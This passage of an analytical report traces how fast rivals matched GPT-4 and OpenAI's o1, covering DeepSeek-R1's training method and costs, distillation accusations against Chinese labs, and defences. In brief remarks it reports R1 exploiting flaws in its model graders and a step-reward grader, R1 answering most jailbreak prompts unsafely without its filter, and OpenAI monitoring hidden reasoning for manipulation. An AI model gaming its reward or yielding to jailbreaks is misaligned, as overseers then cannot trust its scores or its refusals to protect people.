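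Secrecy about the design probably added weeks or a few months. Cottier estimated that knowing GPT-3's training settings saved a follower about 8% of its compute, and that missing code delayed Meta by two weeks. Secrecy may have slowed GPT-4's followers more, because OpenAI hid the architecture too. But followers did not need the same architecture. Llama 3.1 405B uses all its weights for every token, while GPT-4, according to leaks, does not. *Can Open-Source LLMs Compete with Commercial Models?* (2024) notes that the designs of both GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus are unknown, so outsiders cannot tell whether they are similar.

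Comparing GPT-4 with GPT-3 doesn't settle whether secrecy slows replication. The first rival took seven months for GPT-3, whose design was published, and twelve months for GPT-4, whose design was secret. Comparable public weights took two years or more for GPT-3 but only about fifteen or sixteen months for GPT-4. DeepMind had a head start in matching GPT-3, and ChatGPT had drawn far more money into the field by the time of GPT-4.

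OpenAI may have gained more from hiding GPT-4's existence than from hiding its design. For the 218 days between the end of training and the release, most rivals had no scores to aim for and no proof that such a large training run would be worthwhile, although ChatGPT gave them another reason to hurry from November 2022. Measured from the end of GPT-4's training, Anthropic took 574 days to match it, and Meta took 715 days with Llama 3.1 405B.

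## OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, 2024 to 2025: a new method matched in 130 days

Outsiders took about a year to match GPT-4, largely because they first had to gather enough computing power. On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, the first reasoning model. It did far better than GPT-4o at mathematics and science, and Epoch AI attributes such gains to a new way of training rather than to much more training compute. Rivals therefore needed less extra computing power to copy the advance, if they could work out the method. On 20 January 2025, 130 days after o1-preview came out, DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model with similar scores.

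### What OpenAI showed and what it hid

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) gave results for o1-preview, which customers could use the same day, and for the full o1, which was not ready for release. The main test was AIME, a mathematics competition for strong American school students. With one attempt at each 2024 problem, GPT-4o solved 9%, o1-preview 45% and the full o1 74%.

Two charts showed that accuracy on AIME rose as OpenAI did more reinforcement learning and as the finished model spent longer on each problem. A developer could therefore improve answers after training by having the model reason for longer. Sampling many answers raised accuracy further. The full o1 reached 83% when OpenAI took the most common of 64 answers, and 93% when a scoring model ranked 1,000. Human raters strongly preferred o1-preview to GPT-4o for programming, data analysis and mathematics, but not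 for some language tasks.

OpenAI disclosed that it had used large-scale reinforcement learning to improve o1's chain of thought, the text in which the model works through a problem. It did not describe the algorithm, the training questions or the rewards. It published a few examples of o1-preview's reasoning, but customers saw only a summary. OpenAI said it withheld the raw text partly because it wanted to monitor that text for signs of manipulation, which meant not training the model to make it presentable. It also cited competitive advantage.

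That second reason makes sense given what DeepSeek later published. Epoch AI points out that a modest amount of fine-tuning on reasoning text is enough to turn a base model into a competent reasoner. By hiding o1's reasoning, OpenAI withheld the text a copier would most want.

### From 69 days to 130

DeepSeek (2024) put R1-Lite-Preview on its website on 20 November, 69 days after o1-preview. The model showed users its full reasoning, and DeepSeek promised to release open models later. Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview followed about eight days later, with weights that anyone could download. DeepSeek released R1 in January, with its weights and a paper on how it had trained the model.

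| | o1-preview | R1-Lite-Preview | QwQ-32B-Preview | o1, December version | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Days after 12 September 2024 | 0 | 69 | About 77 | 96 | 130 |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 44.6% | 52.5% | 50.0% | 79.2% | 79.8% |
| MATH (competition problems) | 85.5% | 91.6% | 90.6% | 96.4% | 97.3% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 73.3% | Behind OpenAI's model | 54.5% | 75.7% | 71.5% |

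A rival matched o1-preview on mathematics in ten weeks, and an open-weight model did so in eleven, but neither matched it on science. *Reasoning Revealed*, a news article on the DeepSeek preview, reports that the preview also trailed o1-preview on a programming test and on logic puzzles. It lists the preview ahead on Codeforces, a programming contest site, by 1450 rating points to 1428. But OpenAI had reported a rating of only 1258 for o1-preview, 170 points below the article's figure, so a lead of 22 points means little.

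R1 was much closer to a general match. Epoch AI compared the 11 scores published for both R1 and o1, and o1 won six. Two of those six were the rating and the percentile from the same Codeforces test, so each model won five of the ten tests. R1's worst results were in factual recall, where it answered 30% of questions correctly to o1's 47%, and in one code-editing test, where it scored 53% to o1's 62%. DeepSeek had trouble reaching OpenAI's API from mainland China, so it took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports. Developers tend to publish the tests their models do well on, so Epoch AI thought o1 was probably still slightly better.

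To check whether R1 had simply seen the test problems in training, DeepSeek later tested it on the 2025 AIME, which took place after that training. R1 solved 75% of the problems and o1 solved 80%. R1 also tied with o1 for first place in Chatbot Arena's user ratings on 24 January, after an adjustment for the style of the answers. R1 therefore matched o1 in mathematics and programming contests, but it still scored slightly below even o1-preview on graduate science questions.

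The lag changes again with the choice of OpenAI model:

| Clock starts | Clock stops | Days | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview released, 12 September 2024 | R1-Lite-Preview, 20 November 2024 | 69 | Mathematics only |
| o1-preview released, 12 September 2024 | R1, 20 January 2025 | 130 | Broad, with science slightly behind |
| Full o1 released, 5 December 2024 | R1, 20 January 2025 | 46 | Broad, about level |
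| o3 announced, 20 December 2024 | R1-0528, 28 May 2025 | More than 159 | Close to o3, but not level |

*Test-time compute*, a history of these models, gives the December date for the full o1. OpenAI then had the full o1 on sale for 46 days before anyone could download an equivalent. The replication lag for the full o1 is also 130 days, because it is counted from September, when OpenAI published the model's scores and rivals learned what was possible.

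In January, however, R1 still trailed the best model OpenAI had announced. OpenAI had shown o3 a month earlier and reported that it solved about 97% of the 2024 AIME. DeepSeek's May update, R1-0528, approached o3's performance, according to *Next-Level DeepSeek-R1*. OpenAI had put o3 on general sale only six weeks before that update, so customers had little time with a clearly better model. DeepSeek had known about o3 for five months, though.

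### How DeepSeek trained R1

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, explain the method that OpenAI had kept to itself, or at least one that works as well. They began with DeepSeek-V3-Base, the pretrained model behind DeepSeek-V3, and first made an experimental model called R1-Zero, using reinforcement learning alone:

1. They gave the model 32 questions in subjects such as mathematics and programming, and had it write 16 answers to each, with the reasoning first and the final answer in a marked place.
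2. A program checked the final answers. A correct mathematical answer earned 1 and a wrong one 0, and code had to pass a set of tests. Answers also earned a reward for following the format, but nobody graded the reasoning.
3. The algorithm compared each answer's reward with those of the other answers to the same question.
4. It adjusted the weights to make the better answers more likely and the worse ones less likely.
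5. They repeated this 10,400 times, which comes to about 5.3 million answers.

The comparison in the third step gives the algorithm its name, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). Each answer i, with reward rᵢ, gets an advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

If 4 of 16 answers are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, leaving aside the reward for format. Each right answer then scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The algorithm strengthens whatever led to the four right answers. It also caps the size of each change and penalises the model for moving too far from a recent copy of itself.

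If all 16 answers to a question are wrong, they get the same reward and the model learns nothing from that question. The base model must therefore already succeed some of the time. R1-Zero solved 15.6% of AIME problems at the start of training. If every attempt had that chance of success, 93% of groups of 16 answers would contain at least one right answer, compared with only 15% if the chance were 1%. Real questions vary in difficulty, so these figures are only illustrative, but they help explain why two smaller models did not improve on AIME in DeepSeek's early experiments. Epoch AI concluded that most of the difficulty was having a strong, cheap base model.

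The more common algorithm, PPO, trains a second network to predict the reward, and that network is usually about as large as the model itself. GRPO uses the group's average instead, which saves memory and computing. In DeepSeek's own comparison on a smaller model, PPO did nearly as well once the researchers had tuned it carefully, so GRPO was probably not essential.

R1-Zero's score on AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew longer, although nobody had trained it on examples of long reasoning, and it increasingly rechecked its work and tried other approaches. Some of the gain came from the researchers doubling the maximum length of an answer late in training, which made the score jump.

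R1-Zero was a poor product because its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. To make R1, DeepSeek went back to the base model and added supervised training stages, in which the model learns from finished examples. AlpacaEval, in the last column, gives a model ordinary requests and measures how often a judge prefers its answers.

| Stage | What DeepSeek did | AIME 2024 | AlpacaEval |
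|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning only | 77.9% | 24.7% |
| First supervised stage | Fine-tuned the base model on thousands of R1-Zero's correct answers, which people and DeepSeek-V3 had rewritten to read naturally | 59.0% | 50.1% |
| First reinforcement stage | Repeated the R1-Zero training, with a reward for keeping to one language | 74.0% | 55.8% |
| Second supervised stage | Fine-tuned the base model on about 600,000 reasoning examples and 200,000 others, such as writing and factual questions | 78.1% | 62.1% |
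| Second reinforcement stage (R1) | Mixed checkable questions with ordinary requests, which other models graded for helpfulness and safety | 79.8% | 87.6% |

The four later stages added only two points in competition mathematics. They mainly made the model pleasant to use, but also helped considerably with programming. DeepSeek used other models as graders only in the last 400 steps, because R1 began to exploit their flaws.

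### What it cost, and what came with the weights

DeepSeek reported that R1's reasoning training took 147,000 chip-hours, or $294,000 at $2 an hour. By Epoch AI's calculation, pretraining the base model had taken about 2.66 million hours, or $5.3 million, so the reasoning training cost about a twentieth as much. Neither figure includes salaries, experiments or failed runs. The widely reported price of $300,000 therefore covers only the computing for reasoning training on a base model DeepSeek already had.

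Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP in total. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares this with a speculative 4 × 10²⁵ for o1, which assumes that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and that the later training added little. The R1 estimate is firmer, so the tenfold gap depends mostly on the guess about o1. The R1 total includes about 6 × 10²³ FLOP for reinforcement learning, which Epoch AI estimated before DeepSeek disclosed its chip-hours. If the chips ran as efficiently as in pretraining, the disclosed hours come to about 1.8 × 10²³, which lowers the total only to 3.5 × 10²⁴.

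DeepSeek charged $2.20 per million output tokens for R1, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1. Epoch AI attributed most of this difference to OpenAI's profit margin. DeepSeek's licence let people use the weights commercially and train new models on R1's answers, as *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning* notes. By September 2025, people had downloaded R1 from the model-sharing site Hugging Face 10.9 million times.

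The downloads did not include the filter that DeepSeek runs on its own service, so anyone running the weights could leave it out. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that when the company combined harmful questions with jailbreaks, which are instructions designed to get round a model's refusals, R1 gave unsafe answers 86% of the time without the filter and 4% with it. The figure for o1 was 12%. The preparation window for this method was therefore at most 130 days from OpenAI's announcement, and shorter if QwQ's results in mathematics are enough to count as a match.

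### Small groups, with and without borrowed reasoning

Several small groups soon reported building their own reasoning models for the price of a laptop or less. Most had fine-tuned an existing model on reasoning traces from a stronger one.

Sky-T1, from a group at the University of California, Berkeley, came out on 10 January 2025, before R1. The group collected 17,000 worked solutions, mostly to mathematics and programming problems, from Alibaba's QwQ and used them to fine-tune a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. This cost about $450, and the resulting model scored 43% on AIME, roughly level with o1-preview. Three weeks later, researchers at Stanford and elsewhere released s1. They trained it on only 1,000 questions, with reasoning from an experimental Google model, which took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips and cost under $50. The model scored 57% on AIME when the researchers made it continue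 each time it was about to stop early, but only about 60% on graduate science questions, well below o1-preview's 73%.

Like Alpaca's $600, these prices exclude the cost of pretraining the base model and of building the model it learned from. Unlike the broad imitations of ChatGPT, these models improved at problems with checkable answers. They were weaker at science, probably because training on another model's reasoning cannot supply many facts that the base model lacks.

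Four days after R1's release, another Berkeley group released TinyZero, which applied R1-Zero's method to a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters for under $30. Its training used no reasoning written by another model. The model learned to solve Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target, by trying combinations and checking them. This confirmed that the published method worked for another group, but only on one narrow puzzle.

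DeepSeek itself ran a better test of the method. It applied reinforcement learning alone to Alibaba's 32-billion-parameter base model and got 47% on AIME, close to QwQ's 50%. Fine-tuning a model of that size on R1's answers gave 73%. For small models, training on a stronger model's answers was both cheaper and more effective, but it depended on someone building the stronger model first.

Hugging Face's Open-R1 project set out in late January to rebuild the training code and data that DeepSeek had not released. One of its first products was a set of 220,000 mathematics problems with solutions that R1 had written. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on this set nearly matched DeepSeek's own small version of R1. Open-R1 made R1's methods easier to repeat, but this early result again relied on R1's reasoning.

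### How much it helped to know that it could be done

Several laboratories produced reasoning models within months of o1. OpenAI had shown them that such a model was possible, and had also given them a direction to search in by naming reinforcement learning as the method and showing that longer reasoning improved results. A popular explanation for the short lag is that rivals mainly needed to know that such a model was possible. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners managed soon after the first had done it.

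But DeepSeek was unusually well prepared. It had published GRPO in a paper on mathematical reasoning in February 2024, seven months before o1-preview. It released its own preview 69 days after OpenAI's announcement, which would be very fast for a team starting from scratch. DeepSeek has not disclosed when it began work on R1, so outsiders can't tell how much of its speed came from a head start and how much from OpenAI's news.

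OpenAI's hints also left a lot to find out, and DeepSeek tried two approaches that it later abandoned. The first was to reward each step of the reasoning, but it was hard to define a step or judge whether one was correct, and the model learned to exploit the grader. The second was a tree search like the one in AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program. Text has far more possible continuations than a board game has moves, and DeepSeek could not train a good enough model to guide the search.

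The final runs for R1-Zero and R1 took a total of about 278 hours (less than 12 days) on 512 chips. Pretraining the base model had taken about 55 days on 2,048 chips, and DeepSeek announced the resulting model, V3, only 25 days before R1. This suggests that waiting for a strong base model and running experiments took up more of the 130 days than the final reasoning runs did.

Meta learned of o1 on the same day as DeepSeek and had far more computing power, but it had not released a reasoning model by the time R1 appeared. Meta may have had other priorities, but the news of o1 was clearly not enough by itself. The news probably led laboratories to put more effort into reasoning and helped them avoid some dead ends, but DeepSeek's earlier work better explains its speed. Small groups needed more than the news. Sky-T1 depended on reasoning text that QwQ displayed and o1 did not, and TinyZero depended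 on a recipe that DeepSeek had published.

### Whether DeepSeek used OpenAI's outputs

Another explanation for DeepSeek's speed is that it trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models. Fortune (2025) reported that rumours of this had circulated since V3 came out in December and grew after R1. OpenAI declined to give details when Fortune asked for its evidence.

DeepSeek answered in September 2025, when Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) published *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* in *Nature*. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, DeepSeek told the journal's referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that the base model's training data included AI-generated text already on the web. The *Nature* paper states that some of those web pages contained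 many answers from OpenAI models, and that DeepSeek did not deliberately add any in the last phase of pretraining.

Some evidence supports this account. OpenAI hid o1's full reasoning, so DeepSeek could not have collected it simply by using the product. The base model's data ended in July 2024, before o1 was public. DeepSeek also applied its reinforcement learning method to a mathematics model that Alibaba had released in August 2024, a month before o1-preview. After this training, the model scored 22% on the 2024 AIME, against 8% for Alibaba's assistant version, so reinforcement learning can produce reasoning without any examples from o1. However, the model was far weaker than R1, and the experiment cannot show what went into R1.

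Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, told *Nature* that the rebuttal was "as convincing as what we could see in any publication". Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, one of the referees, could not be completely sure, but thought other labs' replications had shown that DeepSeek's recipe was good enough without OpenAI's examples. They seem to be right about R1's reasoning. But DeepSeek's denial does not rule out that OpenAI output helped at some stage, and the company has not published the full training data, which would settle the matter.

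OpenAI made a more detailed accusation in a memo to a US congressional committee on 12 February 2026. The News quotes OpenAI as saying that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs from American models, and that accounts linked to them had disguised where their requests came from. But OODA Loop's *OpenAI Claims DeepSeek Distilled US Models to Gain an Edge* says the memo concerns the next generation of R1, so it is weak evidence about the original. Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, told the same committee in written testimony that DeepSeek had created R1 through a "distillation attack". He cited a DeepSeek paper that described the use of external data. The R1 paper does not support his claim, because it describes reasoning examples that DeepSeek's own models generated.

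## Training on rivals' outputs, 2025 to 2026: how much distillation saves

In 2026 American companies and officials extended the accusation against DeepSeek to five other Chinese developers: Moonshot, MiniMax, Alibaba, Z.AI and StepFun. Most of the evidence is private, but some developers have distilled models openly. Their results suggest that distillation can cut the computing a follower needs several-fold, and by more on narrow tasks such as competition mathematics. The follower still needs a strong base model and its own reinforcement learning. It also can't start until it can query the stronger model, which gives a laboratory one more reason to withhold that model.

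### Learning from text alone

In the original sense of the word, distillation takes more than a model's answers. Epoch AI explains that the weaker model, the student, learns from the probabilities that the stronger one, the teacher, assigns to every possible output. Suppose that after the words "the soup was too", the teacher gives "hot" a 60% chance, "salty" 30% and "thin" 10%. If q is the student's own probability for each word, training adjusts the student's weights to reduce

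loss = −(0.6 ln q_hot + 0.3 ln q_salty + 0.1 ln q_thin)

The loss is lowest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's.

A rival who buys answers usually sees only the word that the teacher picked. If that word was "hot", the loss is −ln q_hot, and the example doesn't show that "salty" was half as likely. Over thousands of similar examples, the teacher would pick the three words about 60, 30 and 10 percent of the time, so the average loss would be the same as before. The student can therefore learn the same thing from text, but it needs more examples. Text also works when the two models divide words into different tokens.

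People now use "distillation" for this text-only method too. A developer who can only query the teacher typically does the following:

1. Collect prompts in a subject where the student is weak.
2. Send them to the teacher and save its answers. If the teacher is working as an agent, which carries out tasks with software tools, save the full transcript of its actions and their results.
3. Discard the bad examples. A program can run code or check a mathematical answer, but other subjects need a person or another model as judge.
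4. Fine-tune the student on the rest.

Stanford's Alpaca was a simple case of distillation. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes two further uses of a teacher model, both in the student's reinforcement learning. The teacher can write new practice tasks and grade the student's attempts.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI alleged

In a memo to Congress of 12 February 2026, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American laboratories' work. OpenAI had begun raising the matter privately soon after R1 came out, according to the Taipei Times (2026). The News reported that DeepSeek and its parent company, High-Flyer, did not immediately respond to questions about the memo.

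Eleven days later, Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had together made more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and its terms forbid this use. It later made a similar accusation against Alibaba, according to CyberScoop's *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*.

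| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | What it sought, according to Anthropic | Rough size in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, acceptable replies to politically sensitive questions | 1.5 billion |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Coding, data analysis, tool and computer use, vision | 34 billion |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use by agents | 130 billion |
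| Alibaba | 28.8 million in six weeks | | 288 billion |

The last column assumes 10,000 tokens per exchange, a figure Epoch AI takes from Nathan Lambert, who researches open models. The true number could easily be several times higher or lower.

Anthropic said it had identified the first three companies with high confidence from technical data about the requests, and that other firms had seen some of the same actors. It caught MiniMax while the company was still training its model. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during that period, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. If that is right, a public release gives rivals new training material almost at once.

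Outsiders can't check any of this because Anthropic described its records without publishing them. Anthropic also has an interest in the outcome, since it competes with these companies and argued in the same statement that distillation strengthens the case for export controls on chips, which it supports. Even if the counts are exact, they don't show how much of the text was used in training or how much it helped.

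On 8 September, the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA repeated the charge in a joint advisory naming all six companies. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that the agencies put the total at billions of tokens since 2024. They also called distillation the "critical core" of the companies' strategy, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026). A token count can't support that claim, because it doesn't show whether the models needed distillation or only benefited from it.

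### The accusation over Kimi K3, and the replies

In a memo of 23 April, Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused foreign and mainly Chinese groups of "industrial-scale" distillation (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). On 22 July, six days after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, he wrote on X that Moonshot had built K3 by distilling Fable, then Anthropic's newest model. He did not explain how the government had reached that conclusion, and Moonshot did not answer CyberScoop's request for comment before publication.

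OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman was more cautious, saying that week that it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had learned from OpenAI's (Axios, *White House draws new AI line on China*, 2026).

China's Ministry of Commerce replied on 27 July that the accusations had no evidence or legal basis (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, 2026). It pointed to the very short interval between American and Chinese releases, presumably because this left little time for copying. That argument is somewhat persuasive for pretraining but much less so for fine-tuning, which is far quicker.

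The ministry also accused Washington of a double standard, saying that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. At least one American company, Thinking Machines, used Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2.5 to produce early post-training data, according to Gordon (2026), in *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory*. But Moonshot publishes its weights, so using them does not require breaking into a closed service. After the September advisory, the ministry called distillation a neutral and common technique and threatened countermeasures, according to Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*.

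The best public evidence comes from Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026), which draws on more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government records. It found that Chinese organisations were using American models' outputs in increasingly sophisticated ways. The findings make it hard to deny that the practice is widespread, but they don't show what Moonshot did with Fable.

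Outsiders have also looked for signs of distillation in the models' outputs. Some Chinese models identify themselves as Claude, and analysts compare which words each model overuses. By that measure, DeepSeek seems to have switched from training on the outputs of OpenAI's models to those of Google's Gemini. Epoch AI was unsure how much weight to give such comparisons. A model can also pick up these habits from chatbot text on the web, some of which was in DeepSeek's training data.

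### How much of the teacher survives

DeepSeek did its own distillation in the open. It used R1 to teach several smaller models, including four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5. Epoch AI compares the results:

| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | MATH (easier competition problems) | GPQA Diamond (graduate science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 37B | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
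| Qwen 32B | 32B | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen 14B | 14B | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen 7B | 7B | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 1.5B | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student kept 86% of R1's score on MATH but only 36% of its score on the harder AIME. It did even worse on science once the table's scores are adjusted for guessing. GPQA, the science test, is multiple choice with four options, so guessing would score 25%. The student scored 9 points above that level, compared with 46 points for R1.

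Epoch AI estimated that matching the distilled models' GPQA scores without distillation would have taken several times as much pretraining compute, and matching their MATH scores would have taken hundreds of times as much or more. These estimates differ too much to give a general figure for the savings, and the MATH estimate probably mainly reflects how easily a model can learn that kind of problem.

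Two other examples cover a wider range of tasks. One is Olmo 3, a fully open model that outperformed the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. That cut the compute needed by a factor of about six. Distillation was only one part of its training, so Epoch AI treats sixfold as an upper bound on the saving from distillation in this case.

The other example is OpenAI's "mini" models, which OpenAI distilled from its own larger ones. Judging by their speed, they may have several times fewer parameters. People comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, but the small models do considerably worse on some other tests, especially those that require remembering many facts. Unlike a rival, OpenAI also has access to the larger models' internal probabilities.

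Anson Ho, who wrote the Epoch AI analysis, guessed from this evidence that distillation shrinks a tenfold compute gap by a factor of several but doesn't close it. A tenfold gap is realistic, since Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.AI combined. If distillation makes a follower's compute go three times as far, the effective gap falls from tenfold to about 3.3-fold. Even Olmo 3's sixfold saving would leave a 1.7-fold gap. Ho called the evidence patchy and held the view only weakly.

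A saving in compute can also be expressed as time. If the compute needed for a given level of ability falls r-fold each year, a method that cuts it s-fold is worth

months saved = 12 × ln(s) ÷ ln(r)

If r is 3, the rough rate implied by GPT-4 and Qwen2-72B, a threefold saving lets a follower catch up a year sooner. If r is 10, the gain is just under six months. These figures are upper limits for most followers, because the formula assumes that distillation helps equally with everything and that the follower lacks only compute.

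### Why more text may not help

DeepSeek taught its small models with about 800,000 examples, or roughly 4 billion tokens. Epoch AI estimated that MiniMax could have taken 100 billion tokens from Claude, conservatively assuming 10 million exchanges. That is 25 times as much, and Lambert thought it could noticeably improve a model's later training. The two amounts are not equivalent, because R1 displayed its complete reasoning and DeepSeek chose its examples carefully, while an exchange with Claude includes the customer's prompt and may not include the model's full reasoning.

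The strongest model is not always the best teacher. In *Open models recap*, a July 2026 podcast with the open-model analyst Florian Brand, Lambert said that many researchers had tried to improve a leading public set of reasoning examples by replacing its teacher, Alibaba's old QwQ-32B, with a far better model. He said nobody had made this work reliably or knew why it failed. The student's earlier training may suit it to text from particular models. If so, access to a new frontier model may help a follower less than the gap in test scores suggests.

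Lambert also argued that distillation matters less than it used to. Transcripts from a strong agent can get a model started on a new kind of task, but after that most of the improvement comes from the model's own reinforcement learning. He put the benefit at a few months in a specific domain, much less than the year implied by a threefold saving and slow progress. He added that distillation can't explain everything, because if copying K3's outputs were enough to match it, every developer would soon do so.

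The technology writer Ben Thompson argues instead that reinforcement learning makes distillation more valuable, because a frontier model can grade the student's attempts. Lambert replied that this would be too slow and expensive. He recalled that Thinking Machines had used some 20 to 40 million attempts in one final training run. The exchanges that Anthropic attributes to DeepSeek amount to less than 1% of that, so Claude could have graded only a small part of a run that size.

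MiniMax's and Alibaba's totals are closer to Lambert's range, though an agent can need many exchanges for a single attempt. A teacher model can also help by writing problems for the student to practice on. Lambert thinks that writing problems hard enough to learn from is one of the main obstacles, and Anthropic says that rivals used Claude to generate such tasks. Token counts can understate this help, because one good task can be used for thousands of attempts. Lambert is probably right that distillation can't replace reinforcement learning, but it may reduce the cost of that stage more than he thinks.

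### Kimi K3's weakness at hacking

British and American government institutes tested K3 in July and found it less than half as good as the leading American models at exploiting browser flaws, though close to them on many general benchmarks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* argues that distillation may explain the contrast. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a collection of Claude's answers would contain plenty of programming and little about attacks. The institutes had switched off such filters on the American models, so their tests measured skills that ordinary customers can't reach.

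Several other explanations also fit the results. Moonshot may have given K3 little practice at cyberattacks, whatever it used for the rest of its training. Chinese models had also trailed American ones in cyber skills since at least early 2025. The British institute had estimated that open models were four to seven months behind in this area, and it considered K3's results consistent with that estimate.

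Tasks with many steps also magnify small differences between models. If an attack takes ten steps in a row, a model that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete it about 60% of the time, while one that gets each step right 85% of the time will complete it only about 20% of the time. K3 could therefore look much worse at hacking even if it is only slightly worse at everything. MarketWatch's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* reports that Moonshot's own announcement acknowledged a "noticeable gap in user experience" compared with the best American models.

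The hacking results are therefore only weak evidence of distillation. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that Moonshot relied on Claude, and expects hacking this weak 80% of the time if it did and 60% if it did not. The results should raise that person's estimate from 50% to 57%. A better test would compare K3 on blocked and permitted tasks of the same length and difficulty, though K3 would also do worse on the blocked tasks if Moonshot had deliberately avoided training it on attacks.

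K3's successes are weak evidence in the other direction. It came first on a coding leaderboard run by the testing company Arena, ahead of Fable. Arena's chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, told The Information that this challenged the belief that Chinese models advance simply by learning from American ones. Imitation alone would rarely make a model better than the one it copies, so Moonshot must have contributed something substantial. But it could have started from Claude's outputs and improved on them with reinforcement learning.

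More computing power could also explain K3's general strength. According to KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026), insiders told The Information that Nvidia chips in overseas data centres were decisive in developing K3. Kratsios accused Moonshot of both distilling Fable and using restricted Nvidia servers. Lambert and Brand pointed out that Chinese laboratories had gained much more access to chips abroad over the previous six to nine months, and that they had more chips left for training because they had fewer customers to serve.

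If The Decoder's explanation is right, filters that stop customers from getting dangerous answers would also keep those answers out of rivals' training data, so dangerous skills would spread more slowly than general ability.

### Defences, and one delayed model

The simplest defence for developers is to hide a model's reasoning, as OpenAI has done since o1. Anthropic says DeepSeek and Moonshot tried to make Claude reconstruct its reasoning, which suggests they found ordinary answers less useful. Lambert believes Chinese laboratories still obtain some of the hidden reasoning.

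Anthropic has also built software to detect large-scale collection of Claude's outputs, and is working on ways to make those outputs less useful for training without making them worse for customers. It tightened identity checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and startups, because false accounts most often posed as one of these. The checks also burden honest researchers, including some whom staged release is meant to help. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google coordinate their efforts through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, according to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai.

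Governments have moved more slowly. In his April memo, Kratsios promised to share information with companies and help them coordinate and develop best practices, according to the security association ASIS International. Commentators at Lawfare doubted that this would worry Chinese laboratories. By July the administration was distinguishing ordinary distillation, which it supports, from covert collection on an industrial scale. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened companies that do the latter with sanctions and a place on the Entity List, which restricts access to American technology. According to the Fudan analysis, both houses of Congress were also advancing bills on distillation.

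The strongest evidence that safeguards against distillation slow followers down is a report from 26 November, The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). It said Z.AI had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, that month but had not done so. A person familiar with the matter partly blamed the safeguards, which were becoming more effective. Z.AI had hoped to finish the model by the end of the year, which would make the delay about a month.

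This account comes from one anonymous source and covers one model. GLM-5.5 also has roughly 3 trillion parameters, about four times as many as Z.AI's previous models, and an increase like that can delay a project by itself. Z.AI still released an improved smaller model, GLM-5.4, on 23 November, so the safeguards may have slowed its most ambitious project without stopping the company's progress.

Losing access to chips could delay followers more. On 19 November an American rule began requiring licences for overseas data centres that supply Chinese companies with more computing power than about 750 Nvidia H100 chips provide. The Business Times' sources said the rule could delay GLM-5.5 until the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot expected the interval between its major models to grow from six months to twelve or more if it lost its overseas computing entirely. These are insiders' forecasts,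 and it is too soon to know whether they are right.

Followers can also switch to distilling another laboratory's models. Moonshot began distilling models from Google and Meta after OpenAI and Anthropic shut it out, according to *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026). One laboratory's defences therefore gain little time if a rival sells access to a model that is nearly as good. If that model's weights are public, nobody can stop a follower from distilling it.

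## Claude Mythos Preview, 2026: a withheld model and the race to use the time

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it had no plans to offer the model to the general public. Its researchers had found that the model was better than all but the most skilled people at finding security flaws in software and writing exploits, programs that take advantage of such flaws. Through an effort named Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had a comparable model.

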